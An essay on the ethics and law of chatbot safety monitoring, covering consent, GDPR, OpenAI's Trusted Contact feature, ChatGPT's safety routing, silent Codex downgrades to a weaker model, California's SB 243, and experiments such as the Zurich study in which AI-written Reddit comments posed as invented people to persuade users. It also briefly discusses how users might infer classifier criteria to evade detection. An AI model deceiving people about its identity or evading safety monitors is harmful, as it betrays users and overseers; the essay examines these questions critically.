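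In 2024 Solove proposed that the law treat most privacy consent as "murky", meaning that it gives a company only a weak licence to use data. The company would have to ask for consent properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk. Under these rules, the novelist's click might be enough to permit a classifier that offers a helpline number, but it would not let the company pass the label "possible suicide risk" to an insurer, even if the terms allowed it.

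### The Canadian findings on OpenAI

Canadian regulators examined a version of the terms-of-service argument in a case that ended on May 6, 2026. The case concerned OpenAI's training of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the now-retired models behind early versions of ChatGPT. The findings do not settle whether safety monitoring needs consent, because the case was not about monitoring. But the regulators had to decide how far a notice and a click can prove consent, and the same question arises for safety monitoring.

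Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta investigated OpenAI together. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) explains that OpenAI had trained its models mostly on text from public websites, then refined them with a selection of users' chats. OpenAI argued that users had consented to this use of their chats by typing their messages after being told about it. Its notice advised them not to share sensitive information and warned that chats might be reviewed and used for training.

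When the investigators tested ChatGPT, they saw this notice only once, when they created an account. People using the free web version without an account saw it after sending their first message and receiving a reply. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta commissioners found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, because the chats could contain sensitive information and users would not have expected this use of them. Many users probably did not realise that human trainers might read what they wrote.

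OpenAI also told the regulators that by October 2023 only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out. The regulators doubted that this reflected what users wanted. People who don't know about a practice won't look for a way to refuse it, and until April 2024 opting out through the account settings also meant giving up chat history. A company could learn just as little from how many users opted out of safety scanning if the option were equally obscure.

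The regulators reached different conclusions about consent. The federal commissioner accepted that OpenAI may rely on implied consent in future, because it now filters out more personal information and the public knows more about how companies train AI. British Columbia and Alberta found that their laws do not allow implied consent for text taken from public websites, and left that part of the complaint unresolved. Quebec's regulator accepted the notice given to account holders but not the one on the free web version, and held that training on chats should have been off by default. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but agreed to several changes, including a notice that people without an account would see before sending their first message.

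In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, Canadian law professor Scassa (2026) calls implied consent a convenient fiction that in this case "moves closer to fantasy". Scassa mainly blames an outdated law, under which the federal commissioner had no better way to permit a use of data that he thought reasonable.

A single notice is unlikely to tell users more about safety review than it told them about training. The regulators held that OpenAI had to give users a choice about training because it could run ChatGPT without training on any particular user's chats. A company can more plausibly argue that it needs to check chats for danger to run a chatbot responsibly. But a suicide classifier looks for sensitive information on purpose, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep such information out of its training data, which strengthens the case for express consent.

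### Tacit and hypothetical consent

People often consent tacitly, through what they do, as when a patient rolls up her sleeve for a blood test. John Locke thought that anyone who travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied that, by the same reasoning, a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by staying on board, though he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Conduct shows consent only if the person knows what it will be taken to mean and has a reasonable alternative.

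British Columbia's privacy law contains a practical version of this test. It treats people as consenting if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable person and they volunteer the information for that purpose. The novelist who sends her chapter to a chatbot clearly agrees to let the software process it to comment on it. It is much less obvious that she agrees to let the software assess her mental health. A user who writes that he wants to die and asks what to do comes closer to agreeing to that, because he is asking for a response to his state of mind.

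Tacit consent may become more plausible as more people learn about safety monitoring. The federal commissioner reasoned the same way about training. But people can know about a practice without agreeing to it. For example, most people know that shops film them, and some of them mind being filmed.

Hypothetical consent is what someone would agree to if she were asked, well informed and thinking clearly. Doctors appeal to it when they treat an unconscious stranger. It also has some philosophical support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kant connected respect for people with treating them as they could rationally agree to be treated, rather than with their actual agreement. Many people would probably agree to a scan of their conversations that might offer them help in a crisis.

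A company can ask its users for consent, unlike someone treating the unconscious stranger, so it has little excuse for guessing what they would accept. It might also guess right about one measure and wrong about another. The novelist, for example, could welcome a banner and still refuse to have anyone call her sister. Even if an algorithm could reliably predict which patients would later be glad of a treatment they now refuse, those patients would not have agreed to it. What users would accept is therefore a useful test when a company designs its safeguards, but it does not replace their permission.

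### Monitoring that protects other people

Someone planning to attack a school cannot reasonably demand that others get his permission before looking for signs of his plan. Monitoring only users who consent would also not work very well, since people planning violence have the most reason to refuse.

The exception in medical ethics, however, covers only severe danger to others. A doctor may not override a patient merely because other people would benefit. The exception also applies most naturally to the person who causes the danger, whereas a classifier scans all users, almost none of whom threaten anybody. A company therefore needs an argument closer to the one for screening luggage at airports. Such screening is justified only if the harm is grave, the burden on each person is small, the screening finds what it looks for, and no less intrusive method would work as well. This argument is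 most convincing when only software examines the messages, and it weakens as more people read them. Reporting a user to the police needs a stronger justification than scanning messages does.

The argument also applies only to searching for threats to others, so a company that uses it to justify running a violence classifier on the novelist's chapters still needs a separate justification for its suicide classifier.

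If a company can justify monitoring users without their consent, it would do better to notify them of the monitoring than to ask them to agree to it. A box that every user has to tick suggests a choice that users don't have. With a notice, the company would have to defend the monitoring on its merits.

### Legal bases other than consent

European data protection law already allows organisations to use personal data without consent. The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, sets out six legal bases, and an organisation needs at least one of them:

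- Consent, which the person must give freely, specifically and by a clear action, and can later withdraw.
- Contract, when the organisation needs the data to provide what the person signed up for.
- Legal obligation, when another law requires the organisation to use the data.
- Vital interests, when using the data is necessary to protect someone's life.
- Public task, which mainly covers official bodies.
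- Legitimate interests, when the organisation or someone else has a good reason to use the data and the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh it.

Consent is an awkward legal basis for safety monitoring because users could withdraw it. Contract is a doubtful basis too, since a chatbot can provide its service, such as commenting on a chapter, without assessing the user. Vital interests suit emergencies much better than routine scanning of all users. That leaves legitimate interests as the most natural basis for general scanning. To rely on it, the company has to identify its purpose, show that the scanning is necessary for that purpose, and weigh the purpose against the effects on users, who have a right to object.

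If a company scans for suicide risk, a note that someone may be suicidal probably counts as health data, which the GDPR gives extra protection. Legitimate interests alone do not justify using such data. The company also needs one of a short list of grounds, including the person's explicit consent, a substantial public interest recognised in law, and the protection of someone's life when the person concerned is incapable of consenting. A violence classifier may avoid this requirement if it records nothing about the user's health.

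Scassa thinks legitimate interests are a more suitable basis than fictional consent because they come with explicit safeguards. They are also better because the company has to justify what it does instead of pointing to a page that the user never read. But the company itself weighs its interests against the user's, and a regulator may not check the result for years.

### Consent given in advance

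In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Some people with a recurring mental illness make a similar arrangement, known as a Ulysses contract. While they are well, they ask their doctors to treat them during a future episode, even if they refuse at the time.

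Such a contract lets someone overrule a person in crisis on the authority of that person's earlier consent. But a competent patient's refusal normally cancels her earlier consent, and an advance directive takes effect only once she has lost the capacity to decide, so someone has to judge when that has happened.

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, introduced in May 2026, applies part of this idea to chatbots. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that an adult with a personal account can name one other adult, who must accept the invitation within a week. (Teenagers have a separate system of alerts to parents.) If automated systems detect that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her contact. OpenAI says ChatGPT also encourages her to get in touch with that person herself and suggests ways to begin.

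After that, a small team of trained reviewers reads the conversation and decides whether the concern is serious, ideally in under an hour. If the user has not received the warning, the conversation does not go to the reviewers and her contact hears nothing. If the reviewers confirm the concern, the contact receives a short message that says suicide came up in a potentially worrying way and asks them to check in. The message includes no part of the chat, and OpenAI's sample includes a caveat that the system may have misread the situation. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe.

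Opting in to the alert is much better consent than clicking to accept the terms of service. The user agrees to one specific measure, chooses who will receive the alert, and is warned before it is sent. But she agrees only to the alert, and OpenAI also runs safety classifiers on the conversations of people who have never opened the setting.

Many users may not know that the feature exists. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that its reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a prompt about it. A colleague who opened a new account heard nothing about it either. When the reporter asked ChatGPT's voice mode about the feature, it suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature was not yet available by voice and that adoption was "good", but gave no figures.

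OpenAI also said that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to someone who is already struggling with suicidal thoughts. Asking that late loses much of the benefit of deciding in advance. In focus groups held by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside and her colleagues, people who had lived through suicidal crises wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, points out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, which could make them less willing to name anyone. A late suggestion may still help some people, but it would be better to offer everyone the choice when they join.

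A person in crisis can also change her mind and remove her trusted contact. According to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*, she opens the settings, selects "Remove" and confirms. OpenAI describes no waiting period and no exception for a crisis. It does not explain whether removing the contact stops an alert that reviewers are already considering. In this respect Trusted Contact is not a Ulysses contract, which would hold her to her earlier decision even if she objected during the crisis.

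A binding version might save some people who would otherwise remove their contact when they most needed one. But OpenAI would have to decide that the user was no longer competent, and a reviewer with an hour and a chat log is poorly placed to judge that. The user may also have a good reason to remove someone. Perhaps they have fallen out, or that person is causing the user's distress. As a compromise, users could choose during setup to have any removal take effect a day later. Even this delay could harm a user whose controlling partner had pressured her to add him.

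Currently, when a user removes a trusted contact, the contact receives a brief notice, which partly substitutes for a delay. A close friend might see it and call, but the notice could equally mean that the two have quarrelled or that the friend was not eligible for the role. Friends can also remove themselves, although OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* warns that a request through customer support may take up to a week.

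If the novelist had named her sister, a late chapter might well trigger the warning. The novelist would then know that a stranger was about to read the chapter, and she could call her sister to explain about the book before the reviewers finished.

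## Whether users should be told they are being assessed

Even if a company is entitled to assess its users without their permission, it might still have a duty to tell them. Telling users demands less of the company than asking permission, because it doesn't let them veto the assessment, so the company needs a fairly good reason not to do it. The usual reason is that disclosure would defeat the purpose of the assessment, because people planning harm would learn how to avoid detection and people in distress would stop talking. The strength of this reason depends on what the company would disclose.

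### Four kinds of disclosure

The novelist might want to know any of four things:

- The practice: that the company assesses its users at all.
- The timing: that it is assessing her now.
- The criteria: what it treats as a sign of risk.
- The result: what it concluded about her, and what it did because of that.

A novelist who knows that a chatbot's users are assessed can decide whether to write her book with it. If she also knows when she is being assessed, she can choose what to type next or add an explanation. If the company publishes its criteria, she can see whether it helps to repeat that the text is fiction, and outsiders can argue about whether the company is looking for the right things. But she can correct a mistake about herself only if she knows the result.

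A company can disclose any of these without the others. Someone who has read everything OpenAI publishes about its classifiers still doesn't know whether they have flagged her. A user whose account is closed knows part of the result but may know nothing about the criteria.

Software examines every message, so a permanent sign saying so would add little to a notice about the practice. The timing of a notice matters when something changes, such as when a person starts reading the conversation. With OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, for example, ChatGPT warns the user before her conversation goes to reviewers.

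In the published protocol describing its suicide classifier, Anthropic mentions distress, fiction, and people asking how to help somebody else. A father worried about his son could work out from this why he saw a helpline banner, but not how strongly he would have to word a message to trigger one. That seems to me about the right level of detail for a company to give about its criteria, though few users will ever open the document.

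Users can also see an intervention without learning the result of the assessment. The banner shows the novelist that something in her chat triggered a classifier, but she can't tell whether anyone now regards her as a suicide risk. A softened answer doesn't even show her that something was triggered, and neither do hidden instructions to the model, such as the long-conversation reminder that Anthropic has used with Claude.

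### The argument for secrecy

A company that wants to keep its assessments secret could argue as follows:

1. If users know how the company assesses them, people with bad intentions will adapt to avoid detection.
2. Telling users will also distress some people who need help, or deter them from speaking.
3. These harms outweigh users' interest in knowing.
4. So the company should keep its assessments secret.

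The claim that disclosure helps people evade detection is most convincing for detailed criteria. For example, a spammer who knows exactly what a filter flags can write messages that avoid it. Disclosing results carries less of this risk, but someone who always learns whether the classifier flagged him can gradually infer the criteria. Telling a suspect that he is under investigation can also let him move to another service before staff finish.

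The risk that some users will evade monitoring is a poor reason for a company to hide that it monitors users at all. Anyone planning a serious crime has reason to assume the company is looking, and the most careful already do, so disclosure would help them very little. Knowing for certain that they are monitored might also deter some of them.

The worry about evasion also assumes that users are trying to avoid detection. Most people who trigger a suicide classifier probably aren't, although some do conceal a plan so that nobody intervenes, and a teenager may lie about his age. The case for secrecy in monitoring for hacking therefore doesn't automatically apply to monitoring for low mood.

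The claim that disclosure distresses or deters people is mainly an objection to telling them when they are assessed and what the result is. Suppose a man writes at two in the morning that his family would be better off without him. If the reply opens by telling him that software has rated him a suicide risk, he may feel ashamed and close the app. A general statement that users are assessed is less personal, and he can read it on a calmer day, though it could also make him say less.

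The size of this effect is still unknown, and vague knowledge may deter people more than full knowledge. The survey respondent who feared a visit from the police might speak more freely to ChatGPT after learning that OpenAI's stated policy is to contact the police only about threats to other people. Hearing only that "they monitor your chats" would not reassure anyone.

Secrecy may also just postpone the damage. People who confide in a chatbot because they think nobody is checking are likely to feel betrayed when they find out, and they will tell others.

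Even if both harms are real, the company has to weigh them separately for each measure. When investigators think a user is about to attack a school, the case for not telling him until the police have acted is overwhelming. When a classifier softens the answers the novelist receives, there is almost no evasion to prevent, and she may form a false belief about her own book, which is a strong reason to tell her.

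The argument also leaves out the harm that secrecy does to safety. Users are often the first to notice that a classifier has misclassified them, but if they don't know about the classification, they can't report the mistake, so the company keeps making it.

I think the argument justifies withholding detailed criteria, and temporarily withholding the timing and result of an assessment from people under investigation for threats to others. A delay is often enough. For example, US courts must normally notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the order ends, even though telling them during the wiretap would have made it useless. The argument does not justify hiding the practice, or indefinitely hiding results from the much larger group of users who threaten nobody. If a result might upset someone in crisis, the company can word it more gently or tell them later.

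### The publicity test

Immanuel Kant proposed a general test for secret policies in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could not succeed once the principle behind it was made public. Suppose a ruler makes treaties but plans to break them whenever it suits him. If he announced the plan, nobody would make treaties with him, so the plan works only if he hides it. Kant saw the opposition the announcement would provoke as a sign that the plan was unjust.

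In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls also required publicity, meaning that people should be able to know the principles that govern their shared institutions, and to accept them knowing that others do too. Rawls was writing about the basic structure of a society, so his requirement applies to a chatbot company only by analogy.

Under the test, such a company's policy is suspect if the company could not keep doing what it does once every user had read an honest description of it.

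A policy that works only if some information is kept secret is not always unjust. It depends on why publicity would defeat the policy. Health inspectors would find fewer violations if they announced the date of each visit, but a restaurant owner who would use the warning to hide an infestation has no fair complaint about a surprise inspection. If a company had to hide its monitoring because ordinary users would reasonably object to it, however, their objections would count against the monitoring.

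Monitoring can also pass the test and still be unjust. Kant noticed that someone with enough power has no need to conceal an unjust plan, because he can announce it and carry it out anyway. A company whose users have no better alternative could fully disclose very intrusive monitoring and lose few of them.

Some philosophers reject the test altogether. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that it could be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly, if secrecy had better consequences. He added that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. A company might similarly reason that its softened answers help people as long as nobody knows about them, but it would then be the only judge of whether they help.

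A more moderate reply is that a practice can be public while some of its details stay secret. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that a democratic government may keep some things secret if the decision to do so is public, so that citizens can challenge it. Tax authorities work roughly like this. People know that they audit some returns, but they don't publish the formula they use to choose them. In many countries, laws that anyone can read require banks to report suspicious transactions to the authorities and forbid them to tell the customer.

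A company that monitors users for safety can keep a classifier's exact threshold secret if it is open about what the classifier is for and what may happen to people it flags. It also has to describe the extent of the monitoring accurately. Someone outside the company needs access to what is kept secret, because otherwise the company could hide anything by calling it a detail.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

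OpenAI's public description of when ChatGPT would switch models was not accurate enough in September 2025. Early that month, the company said it planned to pass some conversations to a different model as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", but users then found ChatGPT switching models in much more ordinary conversations.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement that the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced on September 28. He said OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such subjects. It routed each message separately, and any switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

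The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that sensitive and emotional topics cover far more than acute distress. It described tests by a user called Lex, in which ChatGPT often passed harmless personal messages to a stricter model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness also caused a switch. Other users got similar results, and found signs of another model for requests that might involve something illegal. Such tests can show which kinds of message triggered a switch, but not how often ChatGPT switched models overall.

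Many of the angriest users were paying for a choice of models. They could not turn the routing off, and it was hard to tell when it happened. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, Nield quoted one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater". That complaint has some force, because when a subscriber selects one model and gets an answer from another, the company's own menu has misled him about which model he is using.

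People ask which model is responding only if they already suspect something, which weakens the defense OpenAI could offer that it hid nothing because anyone could ask. Since the system routed each message separately, the model that answered the question may not have been the one that wrote the reply the user was wondering about. If Lex was right that questions about the chatbot itself could trigger a switch, asking might even have changed the answer.

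Neither the risk of evasion nor the risk of embarrassment explains why OpenAI didn't show users that it had switched models. A person describing his divorce is not trying to evade anything. A notice that his message seemed emotional might embarrass him, but OpenAI could have avoided that by putting the model's name beside every answer, without giving a reason. The novelist could then have seen that a different model had commented on her saddest chapter, and asked for a second opinion elsewhere.

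### Codex and the notices

Five months later, OpenAI made a similar switch in Codex, its coding agent, and began telling users about it within two weeks. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable of hacking. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic, but acknowledged that the classifiers might also flag legitimate security work and even work unrelated to security.

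Such mistakes are hard to avoid because a request to find weaknesses in code may come from its owner, who wants to repair them, or from someone who wants to break in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on the day of the launch, gives much the same example. It warned developers that the safeguards might affect their work but did not mention a change of model. The current version of the launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), does mention one. If the original version did too, attentive users could have known about the practice, but not when it affected them.

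On February 12, a subscriber noticed that Codex had become much slower and felt different from that morning. The subscriber turned on the program's technical logs and found GPT-5.2 named in the record of a reply. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the subscriber asked on Hacker News whether others had seen the same. On OpenAI's own forum, in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user posted what appears to be a reply from the company. The reply promised notifications in every version of Codex, with a link to a process for regaining access.

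OpenAI's *Commit graph* (2026), a log of changes to Codex, describes code from February 16 that warns users on each turn in which a safety check downgrades their request. The program compares the requested model with the one the server reports. If they differ, it shows a warning that the request went to GPT-5.2 and directs the user to an explanation and to identity verification.

OpenAI included the warning in version 0.102.0 of the Codex command-line program, which came out on February 17 or 18. That release also gave other apps a way to detect and display a switch. Users of the command-line program got the warning 12 or 13 days after the launch, and five or six days after the Hacker News post, though people who tried an early test version may have seen it slightly sooner. OpenAI promised to add the warning to its other versions of Codex within days, but it is unclear when each of them received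 it.

The first notices were not entirely reliable. GitClear's *Codex* (2026) lists a fix that OpenAI released on February 18 for "false-positive safety-check downgrade behavior". The program had apparently been warning some people about switches that had not happened. A false warning is itself a small wrong, because it leads an innocent developer to think his work looked like an attack.

The table compares what users could learn in each case.

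| Disclosure | ChatGPT, late September 2025 | Codex before the notices | Codex command line with the notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Yes, though OpenAI first described it too narrowly | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
| Timing | No | No | No |
| Criteria | "Sensitive and emotional topics" | Signs of suspicious cyber activity | The same, with no thresholds |
| Result | Only by asking which model was active | Only from technical logs | Yes, in each affected turn |

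OpenAI gave fuller notice in the case where the argument from evasion is stronger, since some of the people the Codex classifiers flag really are attackers, and a warning tells them they have been flagged. But silence offered little protection. The subscriber on Hacker News discovered the switch in an afternoon, and a skilled attacker could presumably have done the same. Users with less technical knowledge were the most likely to miss it, and might have concluded that Codex had got worse.

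The notices also made it easier to correct errors. On the day an engineer added the warning, OpenAI created a feedback category for excessive refusals and safety checks. However, users who are told may still not get a remedy. One user later complained on Hacker News that the switch had come back even though they had verified their identity.

OpenAI has since begun to also tell some users when a check is happening. With some GPT-5.6 models, Codex users see a message while an extra safety check on a request is running. They can wait for the result or retry with a weaker model, and OpenAI promises that this control will not switch models without telling them. It also tells users that the message does not by itself mean they broke the rules, which is a sensible way to disclose a flag without accusing them.

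OpenAI explains its criteria only in general terms. It may run a check because of the content of a request or reply, or because a person has recently sent many requests about cybersecurity or biology that looked risky. In the second case, it may temporarily check everything the person sends to those models, including requests on unrelated subjects. It does not disclose how many requests trigger these checks or how long they will last. This is close to keeping a detail secret within a publicly known practice, but it tells users little about why the checks on them continue.

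A notice may also fail to reach the person concerned. Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' products, without an OpenAI account. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a business whose traffic looks suspicious receives an error code. If the business has given each customer a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the customer in question, after human review and warnings. It is then up to the business to tell that customer what happened. A business that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask for access back before the seven-day restriction ends.

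### What the law requires

California has gone further than most places in requiring companies to publish how they respond to suicidal users. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, became law on October 13, 2025. It applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but exempts those used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. The law could well cover a general-purpose assistant that people also confide in.

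The company must have a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of the protocol on its website. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these referrals they made and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The reports may not identify users, and the office will publish data from them.

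SB 243 requires companies to disclose that they assess users, at least for suicide risk. It does not specify how much detail about their criteria they must publish, so Anthropic's protocol, which gives broad categories and no thresholds, might be enough. The law does not require a company to tell a user that it has marked her as a risk, moved her to another model or let an employee read her chat. A crisis referral hints at this, but she receives one only if she has expressed suicidal thoughts.

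The law also requires companies to say that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If they know that a user is a minor, they must repeat this at least every three hours in a continuing conversation and suggest a break. A company could thus remind a 15-year-old several times in one day that she is talking to a machine without telling her that the machine is assessing her.

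The yearly reports will show how often companies intervene but not how often they are right, since a referral for someone in danger counts the same as one for a person the software misread. Anyone who suffers an injury because a company broke the law can sue for a court order, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But a company that follows its published protocol and wrongly flags the novelist has probably not broken this law.

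The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it, with an exception for some lawful uses against crime. The Act defines such a system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as her face, voice or movements. The content of a written message is not biometric data, so in guidelines published in February 2025 the European Commission treated inferring emotion from written text as outside the definition, but inferring it from the way someone types as inside.

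The duty therefore does not cover a classifier that checks the novelist's chapters for signs of despair. It would cover one that analyzed her tone of voice for despair, though probably not one that analyzed only a transcript. This is a strange place to draw the line, because a shop must warn customers if it uses a camera to infer from their faces that they are annoyed, while a company need not give that warning when it infers from six weeks of someone's writing that she is suicidal.

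European data protection law requires some disclosure. Under the GDPR, a company must tell people why it uses their data, and they can request a copy of it. An opinion about a person can count as personal data, so a label such as "possible suicide risk" on the novelist's account normally would too. She could ask to see it, although the company may withhold some information to protect other people's rights.

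The GDPR also gives people a limited right to an explanation of automated decisions. It applies when software alone makes a decision that has legal effects or affects someone in a similarly significant way. The company must then tell the person affected that it makes such decisions and give her meaningful information about the logic involved. In most cases she can also demand that a human reconsider the decision. An automatic ban that cut the novelist off from years of drafts might well qualify, but a helpline banner or a softened answer probably would not. A ban by a human reviewer would generally not qualify either, unless the reviewer merely approved whatever the software recommended.

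In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice clarified how much a company has to explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, which of her data the system had used and how. The company did not have to publish its algorithm, but giving her a mathematical formula would not be enough. If it claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which would decide what she could see. The same arrangement could work for safety classifiers whose details might help people evade them.

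The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but only for decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. An ordinary chatbot's safety classifier is not one of them. The right to request her data is therefore the most useful of these rules for the novelist, because it can reveal a label even if the label had no significant effect. But she has to make the request herself, and she has no particular reason to do so if she has seen no effect in her conversations.

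## Experiments and staged tests on unaware users

If the novelist requested her data, she might learn that a classifier had labelled her a suicide risk, but probably not that the company was testing two helpline banners and had randomly chosen which one she saw. Online companies run these comparisons, known as A/B tests, all the time and rarely tell the participants.

### When assessment becomes research

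The Common Rule, the main set of US rules for research on people, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. By this definition, a company that flags the novelist and shows her a banner is not doing research, because it only wants to find out about her. It is doing research if it shows two banners to random halves of its users and publishes a paper on which one works better. Many tests fall between these cases, because the company wants to improve its own product and never publishes the results. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, which compares A/B tests with medical trials, suggests that evaluating a minor change to usual care may count as quality improvement, and that randomising people may not by itself turn an evaluation into research.

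The novelist has the same experience whether or not an employee later writes a paper about it. So the more useful ethical questions are whether the company treats some users differently in order to learn something, and what could happen to them as a result. A company can describe both a test of button colours and a test of what to say to a suicidal person as product improvement, but only the second needs safeguards like those used in medicine.

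The first of those safeguards is informed consent, which researchers must normally obtain before they begin. Under the Common Rule, an ethics committee can waive consent if the study carries no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine check-up. The committee must also find that the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver, and that the waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must tell participants about the study afterwards. In psychology, this debriefing includes explaining any deception and letting people withdraw their data.

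These rules mainly cover research that the US government funds or conducts, so most private companies are outside them. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms do not ask users to consent to A/B tests, and that users have no protections as research subjects. For studies that involve deception or sensitive messages, it advises researchers to use a website they control, where they can ask for consent or debrief people.

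University committees can also be quite easy to satisfy. In *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability*, researchers tested adverts for Covid-19 vaccination on Meta's platform without asking for consent. Their committee agreed because the researchers would see only totals, not any individual's data. That restriction protects people's privacy, but it doesn't protect them from the effects of what they are shown. This hardly mattered here because a vaccination advert is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the same reasoning would excuse an experiment that upset people, as long as the researchers saw only totals.

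### Facebook, Koko and Zurich

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) were testing whether emotions can spread through text alone. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. For one group, the software left out each positive post with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. A second group lost negative posts in the same way, and control groups lost posts at random. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages.

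People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own updates, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. These effects are tiny, and word choice is only weak evidence of mood. But an average over about 155,000 people per group could hide a larger effect on a few of them. The paper's only stated condition for inclusion was viewing Facebook in English, so the sample may well have included teenagers and people with depression.

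The paper stated that the nearly 700,000 users in the experiment had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, had decided that its ethics programme did not cover the experiment because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. After a public outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, responded in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He accepted that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule and stood by the decision to publish, but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out. No one had therefore had to justify a waiver of consent before a leading journal published the experiment.

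Koko, a service where people in distress get support from other users, ran its test in October 2022. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* reports that volunteers could ask GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to draft a reply, which they then edited, sent or rejected. About 4,000 people took part, and volunteers sent 30,000 of these messages. According to Koko's co-founder Rob Morris, recipients rated them significantly higher than messages humans wrote alone, and response times halved. Koko ended the test after a few days because the messages "felt kind of sterile".

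Morris announced all this on Twitter in January 2023, adding that the approach stopped working "once people learned" that a machine had helped to write the messages. Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived its users. The Hastings Center's *ChatGPT in the Clinic* argues that deceiving people about whom they are talking to, even by omission, fails to respect their autonomy, and that users had no chance to opt out. Morris told Gizmodo that by "people" he meant himself and his team. He said Koko had explained the system when users joined, and that each message included a note saying it was written with "Koko Bot".

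If Morris is right, the charge of deception mostly fails. But agreeing to receive a labelled message is different from agreeing to be in a study, and someone in distress may not take in a notice on a sign-up screen. Outsiders couldn't easily check either side's account, because Koko had published tweets instead of a paper. No ethics committee had reviewed the test, and the law did not require a review. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reported that Koko's advisory board would discuss seeking ethical approval for future experiments.

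The University of Zurich case is much clearer, because the researchers admit that they hid what they were doing. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted AI-written replies there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 to see whether they could change people's minds, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the total at more than 1,700 comments. The invented authors included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. BGR's *Researchers Ran An Unauthorized AI Experiment On Redditors* reports that the system also tailored its arguments to people's posting histories.

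Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' defence. They said disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments. The university judged the risks minimal.

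A waiver of consent would have been hard to justify on these grounds. People who know they are arguing with a bot will react differently, but the researchers could still have asked the moderators, who said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. One commenter on Retraction Watch's article suggested asking the forum's members whether they would accept such deception in general, without saying when it would happen. The commenter expected them to refuse, but that doesn't excuse not asking. Less intrusive methods also exist. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, though this can't show whether the people who posted there would have changed their minds.

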